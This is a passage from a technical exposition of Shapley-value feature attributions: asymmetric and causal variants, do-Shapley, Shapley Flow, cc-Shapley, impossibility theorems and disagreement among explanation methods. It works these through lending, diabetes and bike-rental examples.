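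Jullum and colleagues cite a simulation study in which methods with lower scores tended to give more accurate Shapley values. They warn that this may not always hold, because errors in different coalitions can cancel out.

### From a causal order to a set of scores

In practice, an analyst who wants asymmetric values would go through the following steps:

1. Write down the known causal relations and have an expert check them. The shapr package takes a ranked list of groups of features, from causes to effects. Such a list can't express that the position of a feature is unknown, like that of age in the gene example.
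2. Group features that belong together. When Olsen combined actual and perceived temperature, the number of allowed coalitions fell from 20 to 12.
3. Count the allowed coalitions. Use all of them if possible, and otherwise sample coalitions or orders.
4. Estimate v(S) with several methods and compare their scores on the same coalitions. Jullum and colleagues recommend the normal distribution or the copula where they fit and time is short, and the autoencoder otherwise.
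5. Combine the estimates using weights that belong to the chosen order. Van de Wiel and colleagues published an extension of shapr, called GeneSHAP, that computes these weights exactly.
6. Check the result. If a single feature enters before all others, its value must equal v(that feature) − v(none). This is worth testing in shapr's own asymmetric mode, because the package is built around KernelSHAP.

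The output then includes the values, the score and a standard deviation for each value. The standard deviation measures only the uncertainty from sampling coalitions, so it is zero when the analyst uses every allowed coalition, even if her estimates of v(S) are poor.

Errors in v(S) also don't show up in the total. If she estimates v(schooling) as 6 instead of 8, schooling gets 6 points and income gets 9, which still add up to 15. The same mistake would shift the symmetric values by only one point, from 4 and 11 to 3 and 12, because schooling enters first in half of the orders. She can check the estimate for a feature that enters first by plotting the model's output against that feature, but a coalition of ten features has no such simple plot.

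The score can't reveal a mistaken causal order either, and a mistaken order may even score better. In the schooling example, income alone determines the model's output, so v(income) is exact and has a score of 0. An analyst who picked the order with the lowest score would mistakenly put income first.

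## When a causal order is not enough: interventions, confounding and colliders

Suppose instead that schooling has no effect on income, and the two are correlated only because wealthier families keep their children at school longer and also help them into better-paid jobs. The data can look the same as before, with people of schooling 1 earning 0.8 on average. An analyst who still puts schooling first gets asymmetric values of 8 for schooling and 7 for income, because v(schooling) is still the average score of people with the applicant's schooling.

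If she knew that neither feature causes the other, she would impose no order and get the symmetric values of 4 and 11. Schooling would still get credit for a difference that family background produced, because the applicant's schooling is evidence about her family.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. E[score | schooling = 1] is the average score of people who happen to have schooling 1. E[score | do(schooling = 1)] is the average score if someone set everyone's schooling to 1, for instance by changing the law. On a causal graph, the do-operator deletes the arrows into schooling and keeps the others. If schooling raises income, the new law brings average income to 0.8 and the average score to 8. If family background explains the link, the law changes nobody's income and the average score stays at 0.

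Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build this into the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ]

They then average over all orders with equal weights, so all four of Shapley's axioms hold, including symmetry. In the family background case, v(schooling) is 0 and v(income) is 15, so schooling gets 0 and income gets 15 in either order.

The marginal rule gives the same numbers for a different reason. It changes only the model's input fields, whereas Heskes and colleagues model an intervention on the person, whose income stays the same only if schooling doesn't affect it.

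They compare four causal structures that can produce identical data. For the applicant, the values of schooling and income are:

| Link between schooling and income | Symmetric conditional | ASV | Symmetric causal | Asymmetric causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schooling influences income | 4, 11 | 8, 7 | 4, 11 | 8, 7 |
| Income influences schooling | 4, 11 | 0, 15 | 0, 15 | 0, 15 |
| A hidden cause influences both | 4, 11 | 4, 11 | 0, 15 | 0, 15 |
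| Each influences the other | 4, 11 | 4, 11 | 4, 11 | 4, 11 |

ASVs separate the first two rows but not the last two. The first row also shows that one can choose the value function and the orders independently, since interventions work with equal or unequal weights. Heskes and colleagues mostly favour equal weights because they think people judge causes by imagining several scenarios. They concede that in a chain of events people tend to blame the root cause, which is closer to what the asymmetric version does.

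### Direct and indirect effects

In the first row, the symmetric conditional and causal values agree only because the lender's model ignores schooling. Suppose the model were 10 × income + 5 × schooling, which gives the applicant a score of 20. If both features have a variance of 1, people with her income have an average schooling of 1.2. The conditional v(income) is therefore 15 + 5 × 1.2 = 21. The interventional v(income) is 15, because giving people more money now doesn't change how long they went to school.

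| | Schooling | Income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric conditional | 6 | 14 |
| Symmetric causal | 9 | 11 |
| Asymmetric, with either value function | 13 | 7 |

The conditional rule gives income credit for the information it carries about schooling, its cause. ASVs avoid this without the do-operator, because schooling always enters first and the calculation never uses v(income). Heskes and colleagues prove that ASVs equal asymmetric causal values whenever the order is right and there are no hidden common causes.

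They also split each contribution in two. When a feature enters, the direct effect is the change in the model's output from receiving the feature's actual value instead of a guess. The indirect effect is any change in the output from updating the guesses for the features still missing. In the new model, schooling's direct effect is 5 in both orders. Its indirect effect is 8 when it enters first and 0 when it enters last, so its 9 points consist of 5 direct and 4 indirect. Income's points are all direct, and there are 11 rather than 15 because in one of the two orders the calculation compares her income with the 0.8 expected from her schooling.

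### Groups of features with a hidden cause

Heskes and colleagues ask for a ranked list of feature groups, as for ASVs, rather than a full causal graph. They also ask whether the features in each group are related because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. A program then fills in the missing features group by group, starting with the causes. If a group has a hidden common cause, the program ignores that group's known features when filling in the missing ones, since setting one feature wouldn't change the others. If the features influence one another, it uses the known ones as well.

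Putting all the features in a single group gives the marginal values if they share a hidden cause, and the conditional values if they influence one another. Restricting the orders and assuming mutual influence within every group gives ASVs. An analyst who reads her ASVs causally is therefore making an assumption about hidden causes, even if only implicitly.

The scheme can't describe cases where a hidden cause affects features in different groups. Suppose schooling accounts for half of the 0.8 and family background for the rest. Setting schooling to 1 would then raise the average score by 4, and the correct symmetric causal values under the lender's original model would be 2 for schooling and 13 for income. Placing schooling in a group before income gives 4 and 11, and placing the two together in a group with a hidden cause gives 0 and 15. The analyst can get the right answer only if the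 lender recorded family background, so that she can put it in its own group at the start.

### Two days of bicycle rentals

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on the daily number of bicycles rented in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an ensemble of boosted trees on 80% of the days. They used the same seven features, in the same causal order, that Olsen later used to compare estimation methods. They assumed that the two season features had a hidden common cause and that the four weather features influenced one another.

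Both 10 October and 3 December 2012 were about 13 °C, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. The marginal Shapley values for the two days were similar and attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. The symmetric causal values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, so they differed between the two days but still reflected the weather.

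Heskes and colleagues find the last explanation the most natural, but they didn't test it on users, which they say someone should do. Their experiment also provides little evidence about the benefit of interventions, because the asymmetric values were almost the same with and without the do-operator. Jullum and colleagues found the same when they repeated the analysis. The do-operator had little to correct because the only group with a hidden cause contained the sine and cosine of the time of year, which are nearly uncorrelated over two full years. The explanations differed mainly because of the choice between equal and unequal weights.

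### Explaining the outcome, or the arrows

All the values so far divide up a model's output. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) instead divides up the real outcome Y, using v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)] to define do-Shapley values. In its example, a video streaming service expects a loyal customer to cancel and wants to know how much its advertising, sales calls and discounts contributed. A model that predicts cancellations well could rely on signs of dissatisfaction that don't cause cancellations, and do-Shapley values would give those signs no credit.

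The method requires a causal graph that lets us work out the effects of interventions without running them. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) permits hidden common causes as long as this remains possible. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) eases the requirement by proving that it is enough to know the effect of setting each feature alone. It also saves computation by using the graph to find coalitions that must have the same value. For example, if schooling affects repayment only through income, setting both features has the same effect as setting income alone.

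*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the arrows of the graph. It treats each arrow as a channel that carries a value from cause to effect. While a channel is closed, the effect keeps using the value from a comparison case. The method averages each arrow's contribution over the permitted sequences for opening the channels.

Compare the applicant with someone whose schooling and income are both 0. Schooling contributes 0.8 to her income of 1.5 and other circumstances contribute 0.7. The arrows receive:

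| Arrow | Credit |
| --- | --- |
| Schooling → income | 8 |
| Other circumstances → income | 7 |
| Income → score | 15 |
| Schooling → score | 0 |

The credit flowing into income equals the credit flowing out. The arrows that enter the model carry the marginal values, 0 and 15, and the arrows that leave the root causes carry the asymmetric values, 8 and 7. A reader can therefore see both sets of values without having to choose between them.

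Wang and colleagues also report a case that favours ASVs over symmetric conditional values. They trained a model of survival on health survey data from 9,932 people and explained its prediction for one of them. Age had a conditional value of −0.26, as if it protected this person, although the data linked higher age to earlier death. This happened because the person's serum magnesium level was typical of someone older, so in orders where magnesium entered first, learning the true age lowered the predicted risk. In the ASV calculation, age entered first and had a value of 0.16.

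In Wang and colleagues' tests on linear models, Shapley Flow had no error for either direct or indirect effects, while every other method had errors for at least one. This was bound to happen, because they defined the true effects as the quantities that Shapley Flow computes for a linear model. The tests do show that a method that gives one number per feature can't report both effects. Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, however, and Wang and colleagues describe their own graph for the health data as an oversimplification.

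### A big breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Misleading credit can come from hidden common causes or from collider bias, a correlation that appears between unrelated causes among people who share the same effect. Collider bias produced the false alarm in the admissions test.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, breakfasts contain 60 units of carbohydrate on average, and

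glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Breakfast has no influence on diabetes. But for a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the chance of diabetes is 97% after a breakfast with 30 units of carbohydrate and 0.2% after one with 90. The large breakfast explains the high reading, so there is less reason to suspect the disease.

A good model uses this, and carbohydrates therefore get negative Shapley values when they are high. A reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the feature they are scoring but set the other features by intervention. The contribution of feature j in the context of S is

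E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

and they average it over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. They call the result a causal context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley value. If a doctor set a patient's glucose with an infusion, the reading would tell her nothing about diabetes, and neither would the breakfast, so carbohydrates get zero.

For the patient with a reading of 130 and a breakfast of 90, the probability falls from 15% to 0.2%. The table shows how the methods divide that fall, worked out from the simulation's equations for a perfect model, in rounded percentage points:

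| | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric conditional | −9 | −6 | −15 |
| Asymmetric (breakfast first) | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Symmetric causal | −19 | +4 | −15 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −6 | −6 |

The do-Shapley values are zero because neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes in this graph. The causal values of Heskes and colleagues attribute even more to breakfast than ordinary Shapley values do. Martin and Haufe call this attribution false. It is wrong about diabetes, but it correctly describes the model, whose output falls when someone enters a larger breakfast. The cc-Shapley values explain only 6 of the 15 points, so a patient who wants to know why her risk came out so low would get no explanation for the other 9. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values generally don't add up to the prediction.

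ASVs pass this test and still add up to the same total. Martin and Haufe use a modified version that replaces the model's output with the real outcome, which makes no difference if the model is perfect. ASVs should also pass their next example, in which a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes but ordinary Shapley values make it look protective. BMI influences both of the other features, so it enters first, and its ASV is the change in risk that BMI predicts on its own, which is also its cc-Shapley value.

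### When the target causes the features

Martin and Haufe's objection to ASVs concerns mediators. If a feature X influences a mediator M, which influences the target Y, then X enters first and gets credit for everything it predicts about Y. The problem arises when both arrows are reversed. For example, if the target is diabetes, diabetes raises blood sugar, and high blood sugar makes patients thirsty. Blood sugar has to enter before thirst, and thirst adds nothing once blood sugar is known. Thirst therefore gets an asymmetric value of zero, although it is a sign of diabetes.

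ASVs favour whichever feature comes first in the causal order, which is the one furthest from the target when the features cause the target and the one nearest to it when the target causes the features. In both cases, the cc-Shapley value of X is half of what X predicts alone, because it averages that prediction with what X adds once someone has set M, which is nothing, since setting M cuts the connection between X and the target. An analyst could restore thirst's credit under ASVs by reversing the order, but blood sugar would then get credit only for what it adds to the prediction from thirst. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where models often infer a disease from its symptoms.

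Martin and Haufe reject scoring each feature alone, which could be a simpler way to avoid colliders, because some features are informative only in combination. Their example, the product of two coin flips coded 0 and 1, doesn't show this, because knowing one flip already changes the expected product from ¼ to 0 or ½. A better example is the exclusive-or function, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If both inputs are fair coin flips, knowing only one doesn't help predict the result.

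### Three thousand random systems

To see how often collider bias matters, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and a target. They drew 30,000 cases from each system and measured how strongly the first feature predicted the target on its own, with the second feature observed, and with the second feature set by intervention. They also calculated how much the second feature acted as a collider on the paths between the first feature and the target.

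When the other feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's coefficient a great deal, but setting it left the coefficient unchanged. The lack of change follows from the theory, because an intervention deletes the arrows that make a feature a collider. The large changes from observation show that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, at least in dense graphs like these, where four out of five possible arrows were present.

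The experiment covers one feature in one context, not complete cc-Shapley values. Martin and Haufe write that they needed no prior causal knowledge because they recovered the causal graphs from the data with the DirectLiNGAM algorithm. That algorithm is designed for linear relationships with non-normal noise, and the simulated systems had both properties. Martin and Haufe don't report how often the recovered graphs were correct.

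They also analysed real measurements of eight proteins, using a published causal graph. For two of the proteins, the cc-Shapley values were closer than the ordinary Shapley values to what each protein predicted alone. This is consistent with less collider bias but can't confirm it, because a protein's importance may legitimately change when it is combined with others.

### What each method needs to know

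The best argument for ASVs is that all of these alternatives demand more causal knowledge:

| Method | What it explains | Causal knowledge required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASV | Model output | Whatever causal relations are known |
| Causal Shapley | Model output | Ranked groups, and why the features in each are related |
| do-Shapley | Real outcome | A graph from which one can work out the effects |
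| Shapley Flow | Model output | A complete graph of the features |
| cc-Shapley | Real outcome | A complete graph including the outcome, with no hidden common causes |

ASVs are also easier to compute. In the shapr package, they work with every estimation method, whereas causal Shapley values work only with methods that draw values for the missing features. Jullum and colleagues warn that drawing these feature values one group at a time makes the slower methods take longer.

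The argument holds if the analyst wants to know only what schooling predicts, but not if she goes on to say that more schooling would have raised the applicant's score by 8 points. That claim requires the same knowledge about hidden causes that Heskes and colleagues ask for, and she could calculate the ASVs without checking whether she had it.

### When the graph is wrong

Heskes and colleagues measured how ASVs change when an analyst mistakenly draws an arrow between two features that don't influence each other. Their model computes the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips. When it returns 1, which is ½ above average, each input gets ¼. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the first input influences the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, or ½ and 0 if the arrow is reversed. The symmetric causal values stay at ¼ each, because setting one input has no effect on the other.

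Their simulations with trained neural networks, 100 for each strength of the relationship, showed the same jump. The jump doesn't shrink as the relationship weakens. Suppose the two inputs match in 55% of cases instead of 50%. When both are 0, the asymmetric values are 0 and −0.45, while the symmetric causal values are −0.25 and −0.20. As the influence weakens further, the symmetric causal values get closer to each other, but the asymmetric values stay far apart until the analyst deletes the arrow.

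Exclusive-or is an extreme case because all of its information lies in the combination of features. In an additive model with independent features, the false arrow would not change the values. Heskes and colleagues also tested only two features, so their result gives little evidence of how far a few wrong arrows would shift the values in a graph of twenty features.

Other mistakes affect both methods. If family background explains the whole link between schooling and income but the analyst assumes that schooling influences income, the asymmetric values give schooling 8 points too many and the symmetric causal values give it 4 too many. The errors are the same if income actually influences schooling. The symmetric causal error is smaller only because schooling enters first in half of the orders rather than all. An analyst who can't rule out these graphs could compute the values under each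 and publish the range, which would be 0 to 8 for schooling's ASV.

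## What attribution scores provably cannot tell a reader

An applicant who sees 4 points for schooling and 11 for income will probably conclude that the lender's model uses both features and that raising either would raise her score. If a feature gets 0, she will conclude that the model ignores it. Researchers draw similar conclusions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the result.

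The schooling example disproves the first conclusion, since the conditional rule gives schooling 4 points although the model doesn't use it. The second conclusion can fail under the marginal rule, even for a simple linear model. If a lender scores 10 × income, someone with an income of −1 gets −10 points for income. The lender would score her higher if she earned more, although the negative points seem to suggest the opposite. The sign depends both on how the model responds to income and on whether she earns more or less than average. She can work out whether earning more would help if she knows that the model is linear and that she earns less than average, but she can't do this with a more complicated model.

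### Different models with the same score

Suppose a model uses only income, incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the applicant earns 3. Four possible models all give her a score of 20. Each model's output follows a straight line between the incomes in the table.

| Near the applicant, the output | Income 0 | Income 2 | Income 3 | Income 4 | Average score | Attribution to income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
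| Rises | −15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays flat | −20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Falls | −25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Rises | 25 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0 |

Because income is the only feature, efficiency requires its attribution, shown in the last column, to equal the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average. She can't tell from an attribution of 10 whether earning slightly more would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the last row, income gets 0 even though the model uses nothing else.

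Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens with any attribution method that is complete (their word for efficient) and linear. Their linearity differs from Shapley's axiom. It requires that when a model adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values have both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline case to the applicant and adds up the model's response to each feature along the way.

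The theorem also needs two conditions. Some of the data must lie outside the neighbourhood of the applicant's value, as they almost always do. The models considered must include functions that can bend like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't.

The proof works like the table. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, one can keep that behaviour fixed and change the function elsewhere until its average output equals her output minus the chosen attribution. By completeness, the method must then return that attribution, and linearity extends the argument to models with other features. Since a model that rises near the applicant and one that falls can receive the same attribution, no rule based only on the attributions can tell them apart.

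Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests. Suppose a reader uses the attributions to decide whether the output rises or falls. Her specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that she correctly answers "rises". Her sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that she correctly answers "falls". The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

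Tossing a coin to decide whether a model is rising or falling gives the right answer 50% of the time in either case, so the two accuracy rates sum to exactly 1. If a reader relying on attribution scores is right at least 90% of the time about every rising model, there are falling models about which she is right at most 10% of the time.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often readers go wrong in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for some simple models. Take models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a person at x = 1. If x has mean 0 and variance 0.75 in the population, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between ½ and 4, as it is in about 31% of the models. The slope, unlike the attribution, shows how the model responds to a small enough change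 in x.

### Whether the theorem covers conditional and asymmetric values

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Shapley values meet the conditions for their results only under the marginal rule. They expect similar results for the conditional rule but say these would need a different proof.

The conditional rule isn't linear in their sense. The lender's model, 10 × income, has no term for schooling, so linearity would give schooling 0 points, but the conditional rule gives it 4 and the distal order gives it 8. Asymmetric values computed with the marginal rule do meet the conditions, because every order then gives the same result for a model that adds up separate terms.

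Falling outside the theorem doesn't make conditional values any more informative about changes. A short argument, which isn't in the paper, shows this for the schooling example. For a model that uses only income, three numbers determine all the conditional values in any order:

- the average score of everyone
- the average score of people with the applicant's schooling
- the applicant's own score

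We can make the model's output rise or fall near her income, then adjust it in two other income ranges so that all three numbers stay the same. Her asymmetric values would remain 8 and 7, so she still couldn't tell from them whether a slightly higher income would help.

### Tests on trained networks

Attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data than for functions constructed to make them fail. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the change and identify the features with the largest effects.

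Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The test of direction was unnecessarily hard on Shapley values. It predicted that the output would rise whenever the attribution exceeded some threshold, whether the person was above or below average. This prediction can fail even for a linear model, as the applicant with an income of −1 showed. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. Nobody is below the minimum, so a positive attribution then means that the output rises on average along the path from the baseline.

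The sensitivity test has a similar weakness, because someone close to the average can get a small attribution even when the slope is steep. So a careful reader might do better than these experiments suggest. The theorem still limits her, because it covers every rule for reading the attributions, including rules that account for the average.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a feature affects the output within some range, one can try random values in that range. If the feature has no effect there, the output never changes, so the test gives no false alarms. It can miss a narrow region where the output changes, but more runs make this less likely.

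The number of runs needed depends on how sharply the model can respond. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of detecting whether a model's output changes by more than 1% when a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray changes by 5%. If the model's output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect such a response more than 90% of the time. A dozen runs would be enough for one feature, but the number grows exponentially as more features are tested together.

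These runs show what happens when someone changes the input values. To predict the applicant's score if she really went back to school, an analyst must first estimate how the schooling would affect her income, then run the model on the new income.

### An irrelevant fact with the largest score

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) tests Shapley values against a logical standard of feature relevance. A set of features is an abductive explanation if their values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and removing any one feature from the set would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

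A hypothetical bank checks whether the country, currency and time of a card payment are normal for the customer. Its model rejects the payment if exactly one of them is unusual, because that suggests fraud. It approves the payment if two or three are unusual, because the customer is probably travelling. It always approves payments from customers with trusted status. This example adds a story to one of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions. They give the function as a string of digits with one digit too many, but this version reproduces their scores.

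The model approves a payment by a customer without trusted status because all three details are normal. Those three facts guarantee approval regardless of her status, and no smaller set of facts does. Her status is therefore irrelevant to this prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva assume that all combinations of features are equally likely. The probability of approval then depends on what the bank knows:

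| Payment details known | Status unknown | Known to lack trusted status | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13/16 | 5/8 | −3/16 |
| One | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Two | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With four features, each row has a quarter of the total weight. Status gets the average of the last column, about −0.17, and each payment detail gets about 0.12. Status is the only irrelevant feature, yet it has the largest score in absolute value.

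A causal order doesn't help here. The bank decides a customer's status before she makes the payment, so an analyst might put status first. Status would then get a score of −0.19, and each detail would get 0.125.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one in at least one of the 16 possible cases. This figure overstates how common the problem is, because one bad case is enough to count a function. Over all the functions, they found about one such problem for every ten cases. Only a little over 1,500 of about a million cases were like the payment example, where every irrelevant feature scores higher than every relevant one.

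They also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets, and the share of cases with a wrongly ordered pair ranged from 3% to 59%. These datasets are small logical puzzles with at most ten features, so the figures are weak evidence about a lender's model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with wrongly ordered pairs exist for any number of features.

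Shapley values measure how facts change an expectation, so −0.17 can be defended as correct. If the bank knows nothing else about a payment, learning that the customer lacks trusted status lowers the chance of approval from 13/16 to 5/8. Huang and Marques-Silva instead ask which facts guarantee the result. The defence supports the calculation, but not the way people have described it. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The customer's status had no influence on this approval in the everyday sense, since the model would have approved the payment either way.

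### Changing the value function

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley values go wrong because they average over sets of features that an explanation shouldn't consider. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score that instead counts how often a feature appears in abductive explanations, giving more weight to smaller explanations. Irrelevant features score zero, but an analyst has to list the explanations to compute the score, and their number can grow exponentially.

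Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula but change the quantity it divides among the features. They set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the payment example, v stays at 0 until all three details are known, so each detail gets ⅓ and status gets 0. They prove that a feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

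This comes from two of the Shapley formula's main critics, yet it supports the defenders' view that the formula itself isn't at fault. But the new scores are also less informative. They are never negative, and they no longer show that the bank would approve 13 out of 16 payments anyway. They also treat a set of facts that almost guarantees the prediction the same as one that gives no information about it. Computing them is NP-hard for some logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values a program can find in polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva had predicted this added difficulty in their earlier paper.

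Létoffé and colleagues also offer a repair that takes less computation, in which v(S) is the probability that the model's output stays the same, or close enough to count as the same. Existing SHAP software can estimate this. They tested it on six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, using 16 or 24 cases per tree. The ordinary scores ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 cases per tree, while the new scores never did.

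The repair that takes less computation changes nothing in the payment example. The model's output there is already yes or no, so the probability that it stays "approved" is the same as the probability of approval in the table. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that scores for yes/no models can still mislead.

### Deciding what a correct score is

These disputes are hard to settle without a definition of a correct score. Bilodeau and colleagues judge scores by how the model responds to changes, and Huang and Marques-Silva judge them by logical relevance. Martin and Haufe discuss another standard, the statistical association property, from earlier work by Haufe and others. It requires a score of zero for any feature statistically independent of the outcome being predicted. Scores that meet this standard would keep a scientist from pursuing a feature that, by itself, carries no information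 about the disease she studies.

The standards conflict. In the diabetes example, the statistical association property requires breakfast to score zero, but a score meant to show how a good model responds to breakfast can't be zero.

The property also conflicts with efficiency. Take the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips again. Each flip is independent of the result, so the property requires both to score zero. But when the result is 1, efficiency requires the scores to add up to ½, so no Shapley value, symmetric or asymmetric, can have the property in every case.

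*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that the axioms define a unique division only if symmetry, nullity and additivity are all required, because other divisions satisfy any two of them. For example, one could divide the applicant's 15 points in proportion to what each feature adds on its own, which is 8 for schooling and 15 for income. Schooling would get 5.2 points and income 9.8. This division satisfies efficiency, symmetry and nullity but not additivity.

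The applicant would prefer 4 and 11 only if they cared how scores behave when two value functions are added. A developer who averages the outputs of several models has a reason to care about this, but the applicant has no obvious reason to. Bilodeau and colleagues have a similar doubt about efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to a total, because meeting it doesn't generally help answer questions about how the model responds to changes.

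### What a causal order repairs

A causal order does help with duplicated features. Suppose the lender's data record income twice. Under the conditional rule, schooling's symmetric value then falls from 4 to 2.7, and the two copies of income share the other 12.3. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* warns that two fairness audits of one model could disagree if only one auditor counts a duplicate as a separate feature.

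If the analyst places schooling first, then income, then the copy, the asymmetric values are 8, 7 and 0, so adding the copy doesn't change the other two values. But she has to know where the copy belongs in the order. If she knows only that schooling influences income and lets the copy enter at any point, schooling gets 5.3, income 2.3 and the copy 7.3. The same paper describes this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation of ASVs.

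A causal order can also make rankings more stable when several models predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can always be all three of faithful (matching what the model uses), stable (staying the same across equally good models) and complete (leaving no ties).

The two lenders from the earlier example show why. Income is exactly 0.8 × schooling, one lender scores 10 × income, and the other scores 8 × schooling. Both give the applicant with schooling 1 a score of 8. A faithful ranking puts income first for one lender and schooling first for the other, so it isn't stable. Each way of computing Shapley values gives up a different property:

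| | Lender using income: schooling, income | Lender using schooling: schooling, income | Property given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0, 8 | 8, 0 | Stability |
| Symmetric conditional | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | Completeness |
| Asymmetric, schooling first | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | Faithfulness |

The asymmetric values rank the cause first for both lenders. If the applicant lost her job, only the lender that uses income would lower her score, but she couldn't learn that from these values.

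## Whether explanations help people check or contest a decision

A lender refuses an applicant whose schooling is 1 below average and whose income is 1.5 below. The lender's model scores her at −15 (ten times her income), and the cut-off for a loan is −5. If the lender wants to tell her the main reason, it can choose among several explanations of the same score:

| Method | Schooling | Income | Main reason |
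| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0 | −15 | Income |
| Symmetric conditional | −4 | −11 | Income |
| Asymmetric, schooling first | −8 | −7 | Schooling |
| Asymmetric, income first | 0 | −15 | Income |

All four are correct by their own definitions. The applicant will normally see only one, and she won't be able to tell from it that another method would have produced a different reason.

### How often methods disagree

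Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The sample is small, and the figure doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur.

The researchers used the interviews to define measures of agreement. One measure counts how many features are among the k most important in both explanations. Stricter ones also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign. For the refused applicant, the marginal and symmetric explanations agree on the top feature, while the asymmetric one with schooling first disagrees with both. If k is 2, the first measure shows complete agreement among all three, because there are only two features. A percentage of agreement therefore means little without k and the total number of features.

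Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on tabular, text and image data. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners mostly chose between them by rules of thumb.

Different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of a network trained only for accuracy. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to prevent this by making agreement between the methods part of the training objective. The researchers take no position on how much such explanations are worth, and treat them as one signal to use alongside other checks.

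Training can't remove every disagreement, however, as the schooling example shows. Suppose a linear model gives a points per unit of income and b points per unit of schooling, and both features have a variance of 1. The marginal value of schooling is b × schooling. The symmetric conditional value is larger by

0.4 × (a × schooling − b × income)

This difference is zero for every applicant only if a and b are both zero, in which case the model gives everyone the same score. The two rules measure different things, so an analyst who changes the model to make them agree still hasn't determined which explanation she needs.

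### Finding a planted flaw

If explanations help people check models, they should help people find the models' mistakes. A common mistake is to rely on a spurious signal, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to that answer. For example, if most X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital's scanner, a model may learn to recognise the scanner.

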